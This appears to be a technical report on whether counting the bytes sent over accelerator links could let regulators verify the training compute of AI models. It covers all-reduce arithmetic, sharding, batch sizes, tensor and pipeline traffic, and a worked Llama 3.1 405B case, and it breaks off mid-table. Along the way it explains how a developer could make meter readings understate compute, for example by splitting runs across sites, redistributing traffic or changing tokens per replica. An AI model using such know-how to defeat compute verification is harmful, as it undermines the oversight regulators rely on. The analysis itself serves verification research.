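# Interconnect byte volume as a measure of distributed training scale

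## What the measure is, and how training is divided among chips

Interconnect byte volume is the total number of bytes that an accelerator (a chip built for AI computation, such as a GPU or a TPU) sends over its links during a stated period. Developers train large AI models on thousands of accelerators, which have to keep exchanging data or they would train separate models. An outsider, such as a regulator or a treaty inspector, might therefore be able to tell how large a training run was from a counter on the links. Whether this works depends on how developers split up the work and which links carry the resulting traffic.

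### Why anyone wants to know

Governments have passed laws that depend on the size of a training run, measured as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as having "high impact capabilities" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, unless the developer can show otherwise. The developer then has extra duties to assess and reduce risk. The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The threshold may change. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon pass it and that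 the Commission had not committed to an update.

California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) listed it as current law in mid-November, but noted that a federal litigation task force has California's AI laws among its targets. The California Department of Technology must review the definition every year, starting by 1 January 2027. Among other factors, it must consider "external verifiability", meaning whether anyone other than the developer could check that a model falls under the law.

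At present, almost nobody can verify a reported compute figure. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, examined the rules in the EU, the United States and Britain and found that none of the three had an independent technical way to do so. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) let developers use any estimation method they judge accurate to within 30%.

Several researchers have proposed collecting the evidence from the hardware instead. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a prover, who trains models and wants to show compliance, and a verifier, who has no reason to take the prover's word. The accelerator's firmware pauses at random moments and stores a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of the piece of the model in its memory. The verifier inspects a random sample of chips, and for each hash the prover has to produce the record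 of a training run that would have led to it. For an owner of 100,000 chips, Shavit calculated that about 770 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of roughly 10^25 FLOP within 30 days. The same chance of catching a run of 6 × 10^23 FLOP would require about 13,300 inspections a year.

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe a simpler method called compute accounting. Meters on the chip count clock cycles or some other sign of activity, and the chip signs the readings with its own private key so the verifier can tell which device they came from. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out six largely independent layers of verification. One consists of network taps, separate devices that intercept the data passing between accelerators so the verifier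 can compare it with what the owner declared. A byte counter is roughly a network tap that records only the amount of data and discards the contents.

None of this is ready to use against someone determined to cheat. Ansari rates on-chip compute metering as "requires R&D", the third of four grades of readiness. Nvidia's H100 accelerator already has performance counters for both traffic and FLOP, but Nvidia designed them for debugging. Ansari considers reusing them the cheapest option and the weakest against an owner who wants to falsify the readings.

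### Training compute

Training compute for an ordinary language model is about 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, counting repeats. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which is 2 FLOP. Working back from the error to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, or 4 FLOP, which brings the total to 6 per parameter per token.

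In the Commission's guidelines, this rule gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP for a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. The guidelines also allow a calculation from the hardware, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak speed of a chip, and the average share of that peak the chips reached. For example, 200,000 chip-hours at a peak of 300 trillion FLOP per second and 50% utilisation come to about 10^23 FLOP.

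The rule applies to dense models, which use every parameter to process each token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its sub-networks for each token, so N should include only the parameters used for that token. The rule also omits some computation that grows with the length of the text the model handles at once, but this is usually a small correction for large models.

### Steps, gradients and replicas

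As a small example, suppose a developer trains a model with 1 billion parameters and 24 layers on 20 billion tokens, using 16 accelerators in two servers of eight. By the rule above, the training takes 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the EU threshold.

Training proceeds in steps. In each step, the accelerators process a batch of data, here one million tokens, and calculate a gradient. The gradient is a list with one number per parameter, giving the direction and size of the change that would improve the model on that batch. The accelerators then use it to update the parameters. At this batch size, the run takes 20,000 steps.

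A replica is one complete copy of the model being trained, held on a single accelerator or split across several. If there are n accelerators and each replica uses m of them, there are d = n/m replicas. If each replica processes q tokens per step and the run lasts S steps, the run processes D = d × q × S tokens in total.

### Four ways to divide the work

The simplest arrangement is data parallelism, in which replicas process different data and then combine their gradients. In the example, each of the 16 accelerators holds a full replica and processes 62,500 of the million tokens. Each computes a different gradient from its tokens, so they combine the gradients with an all-reduce, an operation that sums values held by many accelerators and gives each one the result. All 16 then apply the same update, so the replicas stay identical.

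This stops working once a model is too big for one chip. Shavit notes that large networks have too many weights to fit in one chip's memory, so developers have to split the model itself.

Tensor parallelism splits individual layers among accelerators. Each of the eight accelerators in a server would hold an eighth of every layer and calculate its share of that layer's output, so a replica would take up a whole server and there would be two replicas instead of 16. The eight accelerators have to combine their partial results within each layer before they can continue, so they exchange data very frequently. They exchange mostly activations, the intermediate values that one layer passes to the next.

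Pipeline parallelism places successive groups of layers on different accelerators. The first server could hold layers 1 to 12 and the second layers 13 to 24. Activations would then cross between the servers once on the way forward, and the matching corrections would cross back. If the developer also keeps the eight-way split inside each server, the 16 accelerators together hold one replica. Training then needs no all-reduce between replicas, although it uses the same compute as before.

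Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models. Suppose part of each layer in the example consisted of 16 experts, one on each accelerator. A small routing network would pick, say, two experts for each token. The accelerator handling that token would send the token's activations to the accelerators holding those experts and get the results back.

Developers of large models usually combine several of these methods. They tend to put the most talkative ones on the fastest links.

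### The links

NVLink is Nvidia's direct connection between accelerators in the same server or, in newer systems, the same rack. Engineers call this kind of very fast, short-range connection a scale-up link. In the example, it would carry the tensor-parallel exchanges within each group of eight. InfiniBand and Ethernet are the two common kinds of scale-out network, which connects servers and racks through cables and switches. Inside the server, PCIe connects each accelerator to the host processor (the server's ordinary CPU) and, directly or through a PCIe switch, to other cards.

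On many systems, the accelerator has no network port of its own and relies on a separate network card. When an accelerator in one server sends its gradient to an accelerator in another, the data typically travels over PCIe to a network card, over InfiniBand or Ethernet to a card in the other server, and then over PCIe to the receiving accelerator. The NVLink counters on the sending accelerator record none of this traffic. Some accelerators, such as Intel's Gaudi, have Ethernet ports on the chip, but in general, measuring the bytes an accelerator sends requires combining counters from more than one device.

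That assembly also requires a map of the cluster. O'Gara and colleagues note that network cards and switches hold information only about directly connected devices, and a host processor may have none about the wider layout.

### Why count bytes

The main attraction of counting bytes is that nobody has to read them. O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether a monitor could rely on performance counters or would have to read the accelerator's memory, and they warn that each further kind of access raises the risk of leaks and gives attackers more to attack. A byte total contains no weights, training data or code, though it could still reveal something about a model's size or how its developer trains it.

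The byte count should also grow with the size of the model and the number of training steps. In the data-parallel version of the example, the gradient has 1 billion numbers of two bytes each, or 2 gigabytes, and the replicas have to combine their gradients 20,000 times. If each accelerator sends one gradient's worth of data per step (the usual methods send somewhat more), it sends 40 terabytes over the whole run. With ten times as many parameters, it would send 400 terabytes. With the original model and twice as many steps, it would send 80 terabytes.

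The laws count FLOP, but a FLOP count from one chip doesn't show which other chips were working on the same model. Sixteen accelerators training 16 unrelated models can do as much arithmetic as 16 accelerators training one, but they don't need to exchange gradients with each other. For a related reason, O'Gara and colleagues want verifiers to know which accelerators took part in a run. Otherwise, a developer could report only some of them.

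However, the measure fits the legal definitions only loosely, even when no one tries to cheat. The Commission wants developers to include the compute they spend generating private synthetic training data, including samples they discard. Generating data produces no gradients, so gradient traffic doesn't measure that compute. The Commission also counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. A developer who switches from two bytes per gradient value to one therefore halves the gradient traffic without changing the legal total.

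### Volume, rate and capacity

People often use "bandwidth" for three different things. Volume is the number of bytes sent over a period. Rate is the number of bytes sent per second. Capacity is the most bytes a link can carry per second.

In the example, if each accelerator performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, a step takes about one second and the run takes between five and six hours. Each accelerator's volume over the run is 40 terabytes, an average of about 2 gigabytes per second. A network port rated at 400 gigabits per second has a capacity of 50 gigabytes per second, so the traffic would use about 4% of it on average, though the port might run at full capacity for a twenty-fifth of a second and then sit idle until the next step. If the developer repeated the run on chips half as fast, the rate would halve but the volume would still be 40 terabytes. Doubling the port's capacity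 would not change the volume either.

The difference matters when reading policy. US Executive Order 14110, which a later order revoked in January 2025, required reports on clusters above 10^20 operations per second with networking above 100 gigabits per second. Both thresholds measure capacity, so a cluster meets them once it is installed, even if nobody trains a model there. Proposals to cap the bandwidth between groups of chips also concern capacity, or sometimes rate. Even technical descriptions can be ambiguous. Ansari lists "NVLink bandwidth" among the things that the H100's counters track, and a reader has to look up the counter to learn whether it gives a running total of bytes or a speed.

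## What gradient traffic reveals about a training run

The 40-terabyte figure for the example run is based on each accelerator sending one gradient's worth of data per step. An all-reduce, the usual way to combine gradients, sends almost twice that. Counting the messages in an all-reduce explains most of what a verifier can and cannot learn from gradient traffic.

### The ring all-reduce

Suppose four accelerators, A, B, C and D, each hold a full copy of the model and have just computed a gradient. Each accelerator splits its gradient into four equal segments, numbered 1 to 4. The accelerators form a ring in which A sends only to B, B only to C, C only to D, and D only to A.

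The first half of the operation is called the reduce-scatter. In round 1, B sends its segment 1 to C, and C adds the values to its own segment 1. In round 2, C sends this partial sum to D, which adds its own values. In round 3, D sends the result to A, which adds its values and then has the complete sum of segment 1 over all four workers. The other segments go round the ring at the same time, each starting one place further along. After three rounds, A has the finished segment 1, B has segment 2, C has segment 3 and D has segment 4.

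In the second half, the all-gather, the workers pass the finished segments around without adding anything. This takes another three rounds, after which all four workers have the full summed gradient.

| Round | A sends B | B sends C | C sends D | D sends A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (adding) | segment 4 | segment 1 | segment 2 | segment 3 |
| 2 (adding) | segment 3 | segment 4 | segment 1 | segment 2 |
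| 3 (adding) | segment 2 | segment 3 | segment 4 | segment 1 |
| 4 (copying) | segment 1 | segment 2 | segment 3 | segment 4 |
| 5 (copying) | segment 4 | segment 1 | segment 2 | segment 3 |
| 6 (copying) | segment 3 | segment 4 | segment 1 | segment 2 |

With four workers, each worker sends a quarter of the gradient six times, or 1.5 times the gradient's size. With d workers, the gradient is split into d segments and each worker sends one segment in each of 2(d − 1) rounds, for a total of 2(d − 1)/d times the gradient's size. Each of the 16 accelerators in the example therefore sends 1.875 times the gradient's size, which is 3.75 gigabytes per step and 75 terabytes over the run.

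If each replica is split evenly across m accelerators, each accelerator forms a ring with those that hold the same part of the model in the other replicas. The ring has one member per replica, and each member handles only the gradient for its own part, which is N × b/m bytes for a model of N parameters at b bytes per value.

### What one accelerator's count shows

The multiple of the gradient's size barely changes once there are more than a few replicas. The table shows it for a run with one accelerator per replica.

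| Replicas (d) | Sent by each accelerator | Sent by all of them together |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.75 | 14 |
| 64 | 1.97 | 126 |
| 1,024 | 2.00 | 2,046 |

Going from 64 replicas to 1,024 uses 16 times as many accelerators but raises the byte count on each one by only 1.5%. A verifier with a meter on one accelerator could halve the reading to get a good estimate of how many gradient bytes that accelerator had handled, but could infer almost nothing about how many other accelerators took part.

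Even the gradient byte count is a product of several unknowns. A reading of 80 terabytes could come from training a model with 1 billion parameters for 20,000 steps, or one with 2 billion for 10,000. It could also come from one of eight accelerators that share a model with 8 billion parameters. If the verifier can count the steps from separate bursts of traffic, dividing the total bytes by that count still gives only the size of the part of the model on that accelerator.

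A developer can't get below the ring's total just by changing the pattern of messages. Patarasuk and Yuan (2009), in *Bandwidth Optimal All-reduce Algorithms for Clusters of Workstations*, considered d workers that each hold one value and all need the sum. Collecting the values in one place takes d − 1 messages, and sending the sum back out takes another d − 1. They proved by induction on d that no scheme uses fewer than 2(d − 1) messages. The ring sends exactly this total, spread evenly over the workers. The proof assumes that the workers don't compress the data and that the values are independent. The total includes messages sent by any machine that helps, so a switch that does some of the adding can take over part of the accelerators' share.

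The bound applies to the total, which workers can divide unevenly. Suppose A, B and C send their gradients to D, which adds them up and sends the result back to each. The meters on A, B and C would each show one gradient, and the meter on D would show three. The total is six gradients, the same as for the ring. So a low reading on one accelerator may only mean that another one sent more.

Workers can also skip the ring and send each segment directly to the worker that will sum it. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, used this method for the expert gradients of its mixture-of-experts models because rounding errors build up when low-precision partial sums pass from worker to worker (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Each worker still sends (d − 1)/d of a gradient in this half of the operation, so a byte counter couldn't distinguish this method from a ring.

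### Adding up the meters

A verifier who can read every meter can learn much more. The total over all accelerators is 2(d − 1) × N × b × S bytes, where S is the number of steps. It doesn't depend on the number of accelerators per replica, because the m accelerators in a replica each handle 1/m of the gradient. In the example, the total is 30 gradients of 2 gigabytes for each of 20,000 steps, or 1,200 terabytes. The total does grow with the number of replicas, as the last column of the table shows.

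But the verifier has to know which accelerators are training the same model. Suppose 1,024 accelerators train one model, each holding a full replica. They send 2,046 gradients per step. If they instead form 16 groups of 64 that train 16 unrelated models of the same size, they send 16 × 126 = 2,016 gradients per step. The totals differ by only 1.5%, which is far too little to reliably tell the two cases apart. Yet the single run may use 16 times as much compute as each of the smaller runs, and a legal threshold could easily lie between those amounts.

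Inspectors can also make the opposite mistake and miss some of the accelerators. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how inspectors might check that known chips aren't being used for a large training run. It considers exempting data centres with few chips, but warns that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. If inspectors read the meters at only one of four equal sites, they would see about a quarter of the gradient traffic, and nothing in the total would look wrong.

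A record of the sender and receiver of each transfer would help with both problems. In *Collective Communication Profiling of Modern-day Machine Learning Workloads*, Gupta, Li and colleagues (2025) modified Nvidia's communication library to log the bytes passing between each pair of GPUs. When they ran the DeepSeek V3 model on 16 GPUs to answer eight queries, only a handful of GPUs communicated with each other, and they report the same sparse pattern for training. A ring would produce roughly this pattern, since each member sends to one neighbour. A verifier would have to follow the chain from neighbour to neighbour to find the whole group. The log also came from software running on the servers, and the owner would control that software in an inspection.

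### Sharded data parallelism

In plain data parallelism, every replica stores a full copy of the parameters, the gradient and the optimizer state (the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each parameter). This duplication wastes memory. Sharded data parallelism splits some or all of this data among the replicas. *ZeRO* (2019), which introduced the method, analyzed how this affects the traffic.

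If the accelerators split only the optimizer state and the gradient, each still sends about twice as many values as there are parameters. A reduce-scatter gives each accelerator the summed gradient for its share of the parameters. Each accelerator updates its share, and an all-gather then distributes the new parameters. The reduce-scatter and all-gather are the two halves of a ring all-reduce, with the update between them.

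Splitting the parameters as well raises this to three times. An accelerator no longer has the full model in memory, so it must collect each layer's parameters when needed and then discard them. *ZeRO++* (2023), a later paper on reducing this traffic, lists three operations per step: an all-gather of the parameters for the forward calculation, another for the backward calculation, and a reduce-scatter of the gradients. A verifier who assumed the ordinary factor of two would overestimate the compute by half.

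Developers have a reason to avoid full sharding's extra traffic when links are slow. *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (2025), which covers work on an American supercomputer, describes full sharding as inefficient on low-bandwidth systems or with small batches. But full sharding saves a lot of memory, so a verifier can't rule it out without seeing how the developer configured the run.

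### Compute per byte

The laws set their thresholds in FLOP, so a verifier needs to convert bytes to FLOP. The conversion factor is the ratio of FLOP to bytes for one replica in one training step.

A replica that processes q tokens performs 6 × N × q FLOP, by the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Its accelerators together send about 2 × N × b bytes of gradient traffic. Dividing one by the other gives

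compute per gradient byte ≈ 6Nq / 2Nb = 3q/b.

With few replicas, the result must be multiplied by d/(d − 1), because each replica then sends somewhat less than twice the gradient's size around the ring. In the example, q is 62,500 tokens and b is 2 bytes, so 3q/b is 93,750, and the correction for 16 replicas raises it to 100,000 FLOP per byte. Multiplying by the 1,200 terabytes from all the meters gives the correct total of 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

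The model's size and the number of steps cancel out, so a verifier could in principle convert a byte total into training compute without knowing either. This is an advantage over methods that need the developer to disclose the model. However, the verifier needs to know q, the number of tokens each replica processes between exchanges, and a byte counter doesn't record it. If two runs send the same volume but one processes ten times as many tokens per replica per step, that run has used ten times as much compute.

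Full sharding changes the rate to 2q/b. Mixture-of-experts models require a larger correction. Their compute depends on the parameters active for each token, while the gradient covers all the parameters, so the rate becomes roughly 3q/b × (active parameters/total parameters). DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. For the same q and b, it produces about 33 times as many gradient bytes per FLOP as a dense model, so a verifier who took it for a dense model would overestimate its compute by a factor of about 33.

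### Gradient accumulation and the size of a batch

An accelerator's memory limits how many tokens it can process at once, but gradient accumulation keeps this from limiting q. The replica processes its tokens in several portions, adds the gradients from each portion in its own memory, and exchanges only the sum. If an accelerator in the example could handle only 12,500 tokens at a time, it would process five portions before each exchange. Processing ten portions instead would halve the number of exchanges for the same training data. *ZeRO* states that the volume of data-parallel communication is inversely proportional to the batch size.

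Accumulation saves less traffic under full sharding, because an accelerator that discards the parameters after each use has to gather them again for the forward and backward pass of every portion. With four portions, it needs eight all-gathers and at least one reduce-scatter, so it sends at least nine times as many values as there are parameters.

Very large batches waste data, which limits q. The gradient from a batch is an estimate, and averaging over more tokens makes it less noisy. Once the noise is small, more tokens improve the estimate very little, but they leave the model with fewer steps from the same training data. The critical batch size is the point at which this waste becomes significant.

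Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, directly measured the critical batch size, the largest batch that trains a model about as well as smaller ones. They took saved copies of two open models, OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B, from various points in training. From each copy they started several short runs with different batch sizes, trained for 2 billion tokens, and compared the results. The critical batch size was similar for both models. It was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or about 17 million tokens. An older method, which estimates the critical batch size from how much gradients vary between examples, gave values several orders of magnitude too low.

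Merrill and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model with a batch size that grew during training. It performed slightly better than the original model with 43% fewer steps. On the same number of replicas, that would mean 43% less gradient traffic for the same compute, or about 1.75 times as much compute per byte. A developer could have reason to do this without wanting to hide the run, since larger batches also make training faster.

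The limit also depends on the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into updates. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre et al., 2026) compared the standard choice, AdamW, with Muon and SOAP, which take into account how the values in a weight matrix relate to each other. Relative to a baseline batch of 25 million tokens, AdamW got worse as the batch grew, while Muon and SOAP remained stable up to about 100 million tokens. Mixture-of-experts models also raise the limit. With 8 of 256 experts active per token, each expert processes only about 3% of the batch, so most of the parameters train on fairly small batches.

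Developers have already made use of this. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024 with batches of up to 16.8 million tokens. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro mostly with Muon, and *DeepSeek-V4* reports a maximum batch size of 94.4 million tokens, more than five times Meta's. If a regulator had used 2024 practice to set a formula for converting bytes into training scale, that formula would probably be very inaccurate by now.

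Even with a known limit on the whole batch, a verifier would also need to know the number of replicas, d, because q is the batch divided by d. With a batch of 100 million tokens, q is about 98,000 for 1,024 replicas and 50 million for two. A developer with a fixed number of accelerators can choose fewer, larger replicas, but this increases tensor or pipeline traffic.

The value of q can also change during a run. In one run from *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), the batch size increased in stages from about 1 million to 25 million tokens over roughly 2 trillion tokens of training. If the number of replicas stayed the same, the compute per gradient byte rose 24-fold during that run.

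### A worked case: Llama 3.1 405B

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, to calculate its gradient traffic. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the main configuration used 16,384 H100 GPUs. Meta split each layer among 8 GPUs and divided the layers into 16 groups, so each replica used m = 128 GPUs and there were d = 128 replicas. Each replica processed 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step, so q = 131,072. Meta sharded the optimizer state and gradients but kept the parameters in memory after the forward pass, so the ordinary factor of two applies.

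Each GPU held 1/128 of the model, or about 3.16 billion parameters. At two bytes per value, its share of the gradient was 6.3 gigabytes, and it sent about 12.7 gigabytes per step. The real total was higher, because this estimate leaves out tensor and pipeline traffic and Meta used four-byte numbers when summing gradients. Judged by gradient traffic alone, each GPU appeared to be training a 3-billion-parameter model.

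Meta trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens. At 16.8 million tokens per step, this takes about 930,000 steps, so each GPU sent roughly 12 petabytes over the run.

A verifier who knew q and b would convert this at 3 × 131,072/2, or about 197,000 FLOP per byte. That gives 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP per GPU and 3.8 × 10^25 for all 16,384, which matches the figure Meta reports. The match shows only that the arithmetic is consistent, because the byte count was calculated from the same configuration, not measured. The next table shows the result if the verifier reads the same number of bytes but has the wrong value for q.

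| Assumed tokens per replica per step | Inferred training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 65,536 (half) | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 131,072 (correct) | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| 262,144 (double) | 7.6 × 10^25 |

All three estimates fall between the EU threshold of 10^25 and California's 10^26, but only because the run is well inside that range. Assuming a q of 30,000 would put the estimate below the EU threshold, and assuming 400,000 would put it above California's.

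An ordinary training setup can produce an error of a factor of two. Meta also lists a configuration with 8,192 GPUs and 64 replicas. It kept the total batch the same, so each replica processed 262,144 tokens per step. Each GPU did twice as much computation per step as in the larger cluster but sent nearly the same number of gradient bytes. A verifier who used the larger cluster's ratio of compute to gradient bytes would miss half of the compute.

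Meta also increased the batch size during the run, from 4 million tokens to 8 million after 252 million tokens of training, and to 16 million after 2.87 trillion. The run therefore took about 1.1 million steps. If all 128 replicas were running throughout, each GPU sent about 14 petabytes, and the fixed ratio of FLOP to bytes would give 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 18% too high.

In a later stage, Meta trained on sequences of 131,072 tokens and split each sequence among 16 sets of GPUs. Its table lists only 8 data-parallel groups for this stage, each with 16 of these sequences, or about 2.1 million tokens per group. The 16 sets in a group hold the same parameters and process different tokens, so they also have to combine their gradients. For counting gradient bytes, q is therefore still 131,072, the number of tokens each set processes, and using the group's total would make it 16 times too large.

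A verifier who knows which GPUs took part, and for how long, may do better with the European Commission's hardware-based formula, which requires an estimate of utilisation but not of q. Utilisation varied between 38% and 43% across Meta's three configurations. Mistaking one end of that range for the other would change the estimate by about 13%, much less than a plausible mistake about q would. For this verifier, gradient traffic would be more useful as evidence that the GPUs were training one model together than as a measure of how much computation they did.

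## How tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism change the byte count

Gradients were only a small part of the data each GPU sent during Meta's 405B training run. Most of the traffic came from splitting the model, because the GPUs within a replica had to pass activations to each other for every token they processed. Activation traffic is in some ways a better guide to training compute than gradient traffic, but serving a finished model to users also produces a lot of it.

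*Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021), which describes Nvidia's open-source training software, gives the formulas for tensor-parallel and pipeline-parallel traffic. The formulas start from the size of a tensor, a block of numbers such as the activations for one batch. Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Life of a Token* against treating that size as network traffic. The same tensor can cross a link several times or never leave the chip, depending on how the developer lays out the run.

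### Tensor parallelism

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, represents each token as a list of h numbers, where h is the model's width. Each layer takes one list per token and outputs another of the same length. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384.

A layer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. Each block multiplies the activations by one or more weight matrices and then by a final one. Megatron-LM splits the earlier matrices by columns and the final one by rows, so each accelerator can compute its share of a block without waiting for the others. Each accelerator then has only a partial sum for each of the h outputs, and the group adds these sums together with an all-reduce. Each layer needs two all-reduces in the forward pass and two in the backward pass.

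Each all-reduce covers one value per token for each unit of width. In a ring of p accelerators, each one sends 2(p − 1)/p times that amount, so for all four operations

values sent per accelerator per layer = 8 × tokens × h × (p − 1)/p.

Meta used p = 8, and each replica processed 131,072 tokens per step. Multiplying the tokens by the width gives 2.15 billion values. Multiplying that by 8 × 7/8 gives 15 billion values per layer, or 30.1 gigabytes at two bytes each. The model's 126 layers were spread over 16 pipeline stages, an average of 7.875 layers per GPU. Each GPU therefore sent about 237 gigabytes of tensor traffic per step, nearly 19 times its 12.7 gigabytes of gradient traffic.

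The amount of data sent varied a little between GPUs. Meta originally planned 128 layers but removed one each from the first and last pipeline stages to balance memory and computation (Chu, Xie et al., 2025, *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies*). GPUs in those two stages held seven layers and sent about 210 gigabytes, while the rest held eight and sent about 240.

The next block can't start until the all-reduce has finished, so slow links slow down training. Narayanan and colleagues recommend keeping p no larger than the number of GPUs in a server, which keeps the traffic on NVLink. Many developers also split each all-reduce into a reduce-scatter and an all-gather, and place them at different points in the layer to save memory. This is usually called sequence parallelism, and it sends about the same number of bytes.

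### Converting tensor traffic into compute

Narayanan and colleagues count 24h² FLOP per token for the forward pass through one layer, leaving out a term for attention that is small when the text is short. The backward pass takes twice as much, for a total of 72h². The p accelerators share this work equally. With 16-bit values, each of them sends 16h(p − 1)/p bytes per token in the same layer, which gives

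compute per tensor byte ≈ (72h²/p) / (16h(p − 1)/p) = 4.5h/(p − 1).

For the 405B model, the ratio is about 10,500 FLOP per byte. Multiplying this by 237 gigabytes per GPU per step gives 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP, which matches the estimate from the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

Tensor traffic grows with the number of tokens processed, regardless of the number of tokens per step, which caused the most trouble with gradient traffic. In Meta's smaller configuration, each GPU's tensor traffic would have doubled along with its computation, although its gradient traffic hardly changed. Meta's increases in batch size during the run don't change the total. Each of the 16,384 GPUs sends about 220 petabytes of tensor traffic over 15.6 trillion tokens, whether that takes 930,000 steps or 1.1 million.

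A verifier needs to know the model's width, h, and the degree of tensor parallelism, p. Width varies less than parameter count, because developers make bigger models deeper as well as wider. Narayanan and colleagues list seven models trained with p = 8, from 18 billion parameters to 1 trillion. The largest has 55 times as many parameters as the smallest but is only about four times as wide, so the ratio of computation to tensor-parallel traffic rises from about 4,000 to 16,500 FLOP per byte. An error in p can matter more than an error in h. At the same width, a run with p = 2 does seven times as much computation per byte of tensor-parallel traffic as one with p = 8.

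Published reports don't always include these numbers. Avesani and colleagues complain that technical reports on leading models often omit the parallelism strategy, accelerator placement and network layout, or describe them inconsistently.

Activation recomputation can also make the conversion inaccurate. To save memory, a developer can discard most activations after the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. This extra forward pass raises the arithmetic from 72h² to 96h² per token. If the accelerators also repeat the forward pass's two all-reduces, tensor traffic rises by half, and a verifier using the ordinary formula would overestimate the 6 FLOP figure by half. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* notes that Meta didn't need recomputation when training on sequences of 8,192 tokens.

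### Training and serving on the same links

Serving a model (inference) requires only the forward pass, but if the developer has split each layer across several accelerators, those accelerators still have to combine their partial sums.

| | Training | Serving |
|---|---|---|
| All-reduces per layer | 4 | 2 |
| FLOP per token per layer | 72h² | 24h² |
| FLOP per tensor byte (16-bit values) | 4.5h/(p − 1) | 3h/(p − 1) |
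| The same for the 405B model, p = 8 | 10,500 | 7,000 |

*Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference* (Xu, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for communication during serving. It includes the same two all-reduces per layer, plus one for the embedding step, which turns tokens into lists of numbers. The researchers profiled Llama models on servers with four H100 GPUs, sending one request at a time, and found that the number of operations and the size of each message closely matched the formula.

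Serving sends half as many tensor-parallel bytes per token as training but does only a third of the arithmetic. A GPU training the 405B model at 400 trillion FLOP per second, the speed Meta reports, sends about 38 gigabytes per second of tensor-parallel traffic. A GPU serving the same model at two-thirds of that speed sends traffic at the same rate, so an NVLink counter alone gives little basis for telling training from serving.

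Adding a FLOP counter helps less than the table suggests, because a verifier must also know the model's width to use the difference between 4.5 and 3. For example, a measurement of 7,000 FLOP per NVLink byte on a group of eight GPUs could come from serving the 405B model or from training a model with a width of about 10,900, which would probably have around 100 billion parameters.

The most common type of operation doesn't distinguish training from inference. In their DeepSeek V3 inference test, Gupta and colleagues logged more than 600,000 all-reduces and about 3,000 all-gathers. They found that all-reduces also dominate training and fine-tuning, where transfers are much larger.

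Message size is more promising, at least for one user's request. After reading the prompt, a model writes its answer one token at a time, so each all-reduce covers only 8 kilobytes with Llama 3.1 8B, which has a width of 4,096. In Meta's training run, each all-reduce for a single 8,192-token sequence covers 268 megabytes. But a company serving many users combines their requests, which makes the messages larger. The 405B model would also produce the same 268-megabyte operation when reading a prompt of 8,192 tokens.

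### Pipeline parallelism

Each pipeline stage (one group of layers) sends tokens × h values to the next stage in the forward pass and receives a gradient of the same size in the backward pass. Because one accelerator sends and one receives, the transfer needs no all-reduce and the factor of 2(p − 1)/p does not apply.

A replica processes its tokens in portions called micro-batches, so that one pipeline stage can work on the second portion while the next stage works on the first. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025) calculates the size of each transfer between stages by multiplying the number of sequences in a micro-batch, the tokens per sequence, the width and the bytes per value. With four sequences of 2,048 tokens, a width of 8,192 and two bytes per value, each transfer is 134 megabytes. For a given micro-batch size, the total per step grows in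 proportion to the number of micro-batches.

For the 405B model, the activations for 131,072 tokens take up 4.3 gigabytes. A GPU in a middle stage sends that much forward and that much back, or 8.6 gigabytes per step. The first and last stages each have only one neighbour, so they send half as much.

Two common changes to this scheme move the figure in opposite directions. Under tensor parallelism, all eight GPUs in a group finish a layer with identical copies of its output. If each sends its full copy to its counterpart in the next server, the network carries the same data eight times. Narayanan and colleagues instead have each GPU send a different eighth of the output over InfiniBand, and the receiving group reassembles it over NVLink. This cuts network traffic to 1.1 gigabytes per GPU but adds 7.5 gigabytes on NVLink, so the total is still 8.6 gigabytes.

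The other change, an interleaved schedule, reduces the time accelerators spend waiting at the start and end of each step. For example, an accelerator might hold layers 1, 2, 9 and 10 instead of layers 1 to 4. Activations then pass through each accelerator several times, and traffic rises in proportion to the number of separate groups of layers it holds. According to Chu and colleagues, Meta gave each layer its own stage, so most GPUs held eight stages.

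| Pipeline traffic per middle-stage GPU per step, sent between servers | Each GPU sends the full tensor | Each GPU sends an eighth |
|---|---|---|
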